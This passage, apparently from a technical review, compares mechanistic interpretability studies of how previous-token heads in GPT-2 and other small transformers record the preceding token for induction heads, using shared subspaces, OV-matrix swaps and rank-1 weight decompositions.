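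### A record of "John" or a record of "some name"

A record can also be clean but coarse. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, split each weight matrix of GPT-2 small into thousands of rank-1 pieces. Each piece reads one direction, writes one direction, and is active on only some tokens. They train the pieces together with a set of directions in the residual stream, so that researchers can interpret each piece by the information it reads or writes.

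Cao and colleagues traced the same Mary and John prompt. Two of the pieces that write L4H11's output stood out at "went", one active after names like John, James and Joan, and the other after names in general. In the induction head L5H5, the attention from the second "John" to "went" came mainly from a query piece for names and a key piece for tokens that follow a name. Deleting this pair removed the induction pattern entirely. They found no piece in L5H5 that specifically represented "the token after John".

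Matching names in general can't be the whole mechanism. Both "and" and "went" follow a name, so a head that matched only on a preceding name could not distinguish them. Huang and Hahn's swap would also have had no effect, because both words follow a name in both versions of the prompt. The drop of 3.60 means that later heads use information about which name came before. Cao and colleagues suggest that splitting each matrix into more pieces might reveal that information.

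The two results are consistent if the records of different names share a large component and differ in a smaller one. This overlap is likely when similar tokens have similar embeddings and 64 dimensions have to represent the whole vocabulary. A test of whether the previous token can be read out cleanly should therefore check whether the decoder can distinguish "John" from "James", which is harder than distinguishing "John" from "under".

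How much detail a head records also depends on what the later head needs. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, trained a two-layer model with one head per layer on random tokens from a vocabulary of 128. A marker token appeared once at a random position and again at the end, and the model had to output the token that had followed the first marker. The first head therefore had to record only whether the previous token was the marker. When they split the weights into rank-1 pieces, the first head's value matrix needed one piece. The second head had to copy any of the possible tokens, and its value matrix needed 11 pieces.

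A record can take up just one dimension if the task requires only a yes or no. Tests on narrow sets of prompts may therefore miss part of the record. For example, if all the previous tokens in a test are names, the test may reveal only the part that separates names from one another.

### One subspace for many heads

In 2024, a year before Huang and Hahn's study, Song and colleagues examined the record through the heads that read it, using GPT-2 and several models with 7 to 11 billion parameters. They ranked each model's heads by previous-token score and by induction score on repeated blocks of random tokens. From the top of each list, they kept the heads whose product $W'_{QK}W_{OV}$ had a strong diagonal. This left an average of nine previous-token heads and seven induction heads per model.

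In the first experiment, swapping OV matrices among the previous-token heads reduced the probability of correct copying only mildly, while replacing them with OV matrices from randomly chosen other heads reduced it much more. The same was true of the induction heads' QK matrices.

Exchanging the heads' OV matrices tests whether the heads encode tokens the same way, as well as whether they write into the same subspace. Two heads could use the same 64 dimensions but assign tokens to different directions within them, so that one head's record of "cat" looked like the other's record of "Tuesday". The exchange would then scramble the records. The exchange's mild effect suggests that the heads use roughly the same code.

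In the second experiment, Song and colleagues estimated the shared subspace. They stacked the QK matrices of the induction heads and used singular value decomposition to find the directions that the heads' keys read most strongly. They kept the top 50 directions for GPT-2, and one twentieth of the stream's dimensions for the other models. With these directions as the columns of $V$, they edited the QK matrices of a quarter of all the model's heads in one of two ways:

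$$\text{keep:}\;\; W_{QK}\,V V^\top \qquad\qquad \text{remove:}\;\; W_{QK}\,(I - V V^\top)$$

After the first edit, the keys of these heads can depend only on what lies in the subspace, and after the second, only on what lies outside it. Song and colleagues then showed the models a block of random tokens three times and measured how well they predicted the third copy. Removing the subspace lowered accuracy a lot, while keeping only the subspace lowered it slightly.

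Removing the subspace would do some damage to the induction heads whatever it contained, because the edit takes away the directions they read most strongly. The mild loss from keeping only the subspace is more informative. If GPT-2's induction heads each read a separate 64-dimensional subspace, seven of them would cover 448 dimensions. Fifty directions could hold only about a ninth of these, so most of the heads should fail.

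Song and colleagues call the shared directions a bridge subspace, and suggest that models use such subspaces whenever early heads pass intermediate results to later ones. Their experiments give causal evidence that the subspace matters for copying. But they chose the directions based on what the induction heads read, and didn't test whether a decoder could recover the current token from them, so the subspace could contain information besides the record.

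### Several heads with different subspaces

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* suggests a different arrangement. The model it studies has four layers, 67 million parameters and rotary embeddings. Its residual stream has 768 dimensions, and each layer has six heads of 128 dimensions. The researchers trained the model on text from the Pile, a large collection of documents, then split its 24 weight matrices into rank-1 pieces.

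The pieces were trained to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible necessary on any given input. It has to be possible to remove any combination of the unnecessary pieces without much effect on the output, even when an optimizer searches for the most damaging combination. About 10,000 pieces are in use, of which about 205 are necessary for a typical token. Running the model with only the necessary pieces for each token raises its loss from 2.71 to about 2.94, and a long enough search still finds combinations whose removal wrecks the output.

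The strongest previous-token head, L1H1, puts only about 60% of its attention on the previous position, and several other heads in the same layer also attend there. One piece of the query weights and one piece of the key weights produce much of this behaviour in several heads at once. Both pieces are active on more than 96% of tokens, and together they favour recent positions. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly.

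The researchers then examined whether these heads also move the same information. For the directions that a head writes, they computed $M_h = W_{OV}^h W_{OV}^{h\top}$ and compared two heads $a$ and $b$ by

$$\frac{\langle M_a, M_b \rangle_F}{\lVert M_a \rVert_F \,\lVert M_b \rVert_F}$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle_F$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and sums the results. The measure is 1 if the heads write the same directions in the same proportions, and 0 if their directions are all perpendicular. Two random heads of this size score about $128/(768+128+1) \approx 0.14$. For the directions that a head reads, the researchers used $W_{OV}^{h\top} W_{OV}^h$ instead. They also gave more weight to directions in which the stream varies more, and simulated a matching random baseline.

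The researchers left out L1H4, which hardly takes part in the previous-token behaviour, and compared the other five heads. Overlap between the subspaces these heads read from was close to the random baseline or slightly below it, while overlap between the subspaces they write to was close to the baseline or slightly above it. A heading in the paper calls the subspaces "non-overlapping", but the researchers describe the effects as very weak and conclude only that the result "weakly suggests" distinct subspaces. They suggest that this arrangement may let several heads read more of the previous token's information than a single head could.

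A score near the baseline means that the heads are about as distinct as chance would make them. It doesn't show that training separated them. Six perpendicular subspaces of 128 dimensions would exactly fill the 768-dimensional residual stream, so each head could have had its own, with zero overlap.

The measure also covers everything a head does, so two heads could write the previous token into the same few directions and still have low overall overlap because they differ in everything else. L1H1, for example, spends about 40% of its attention elsewhere, and one of its other roles is to attend to earlier punctuation. Limiting the data to tokens on which a certain piece is active didn't isolate the previous-token behaviour, because the key piece for recent positions is active almost everywhere.

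Cao and colleagues dispute how well the underlying method works in larger models. They gave a judge model five texts, four on which one piece was active and one on which a different piece was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. For pieces from the method of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the judge was right 37% of the time in GPT-2 small, but only 20% in Gemma-2-2B and 22% in Qwen-3-8B. For pieces from Cao and colleagues' own method, it was right between 57% and 68% of the time. This is a reason to doubt that the pieces would be as easy to interpret in larger models. It hardly affects the overlap scores, because those come from each head's complete weights.

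### Whether both pictures can be true

Song and colleagues found one subspace that many previous-token heads share, whereas *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* found heads that look no more alike than random ones. The two studies used different models and also selected heads differently. Song and colleagues searched all layers for the strongest previous-token heads and kept those that matched an induction head. Heads whose output is read by the same induction heads are likely to encode the previous token in the same way. The other study compared neighbouring heads in a single layer, most of which attend only weakly to the previous token, and didn't select them by whether an induction head reads their output.

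The low overlap scores are also compatible with both pictures, provided that the shared subspace is small or that each head fills only part of a larger one. Suppose that two heads each write with equal strength in 128 of 768 dimensions. If these dimensions were random, the overlap would be about 0.17. If the heads had ten directions in common and the rest were random, it would be about 0.22, which could easily be described as "slightly above" the baseline. With 38 directions in common, the twentieth of the stream that Song and colleagues used for their larger models, it would be about 0.38.

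The shared subspace is harder to reconcile with "mostly different subspaces" in GPT-2, where each head has 64 dimensions and the shared subspace has 50. If every previous-token head filled that subspace, any two of them would share nearly four fifths of their directions, and "mostly different subspaces" would be wrong for those heads. Song and colleagues' exchange of OV matrices also suggests that the heads write similarly wherever it matters for copying.

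Heads may differ because they record different information. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) describes small transformers in which one first-layer head copies the previous token and another copies the token two back. The second layer then attends to positions where both tokens match. The two first-layer heads need to write to different subspaces, or at least use different codes, because otherwise the order of the two tokens would be lost, as with a plain copy. In the four-layer model, the pair of pieces behind the previous-token behaviour favours recent positions in general, so that model's heads may also be recording tokens at different distances.

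Looking for the record in individual heads may also be a mistake. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a model to imitate an attention layer of an 18-layer transformer using features that each move one kind of information. When they allowed each feature to use only one head, the imitation typically needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. They also found signs that features extend across layers. They present the work as preliminary, and it doesn't deal specifically with the previous token. But if several heads each contribute part of a record, comparing heads in pairs won't show how clean the complete record is.

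Huang and Hahn's result seems to favour a single subspace in GPT-2, since nearly the whole effect of swapping the names came from one, but their algorithm merges blocks that share a lot of information. If two heads each recorded the previous token in a different 32-dimensional block, the blocks would be highly redundant, and the algorithm would probably join them into a single 64-dimensional subspace. The result would look the same as if both heads had written into one shared subspace from the start.

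Applying both kinds of test to the same heads would separate these possibilities. GPT-2's L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11 are natural candidates because they all attend strongly to the previous token and write before the main induction heads. If they share a code, their write subspaces should overlap well above the chance level of about 0.08 for heads of this size, and swapping their OV matrices should have little effect on induction. If each has its own code, swapping them should disrupt induction, even though a decoder trained on the whole stream could still recover the previous token.
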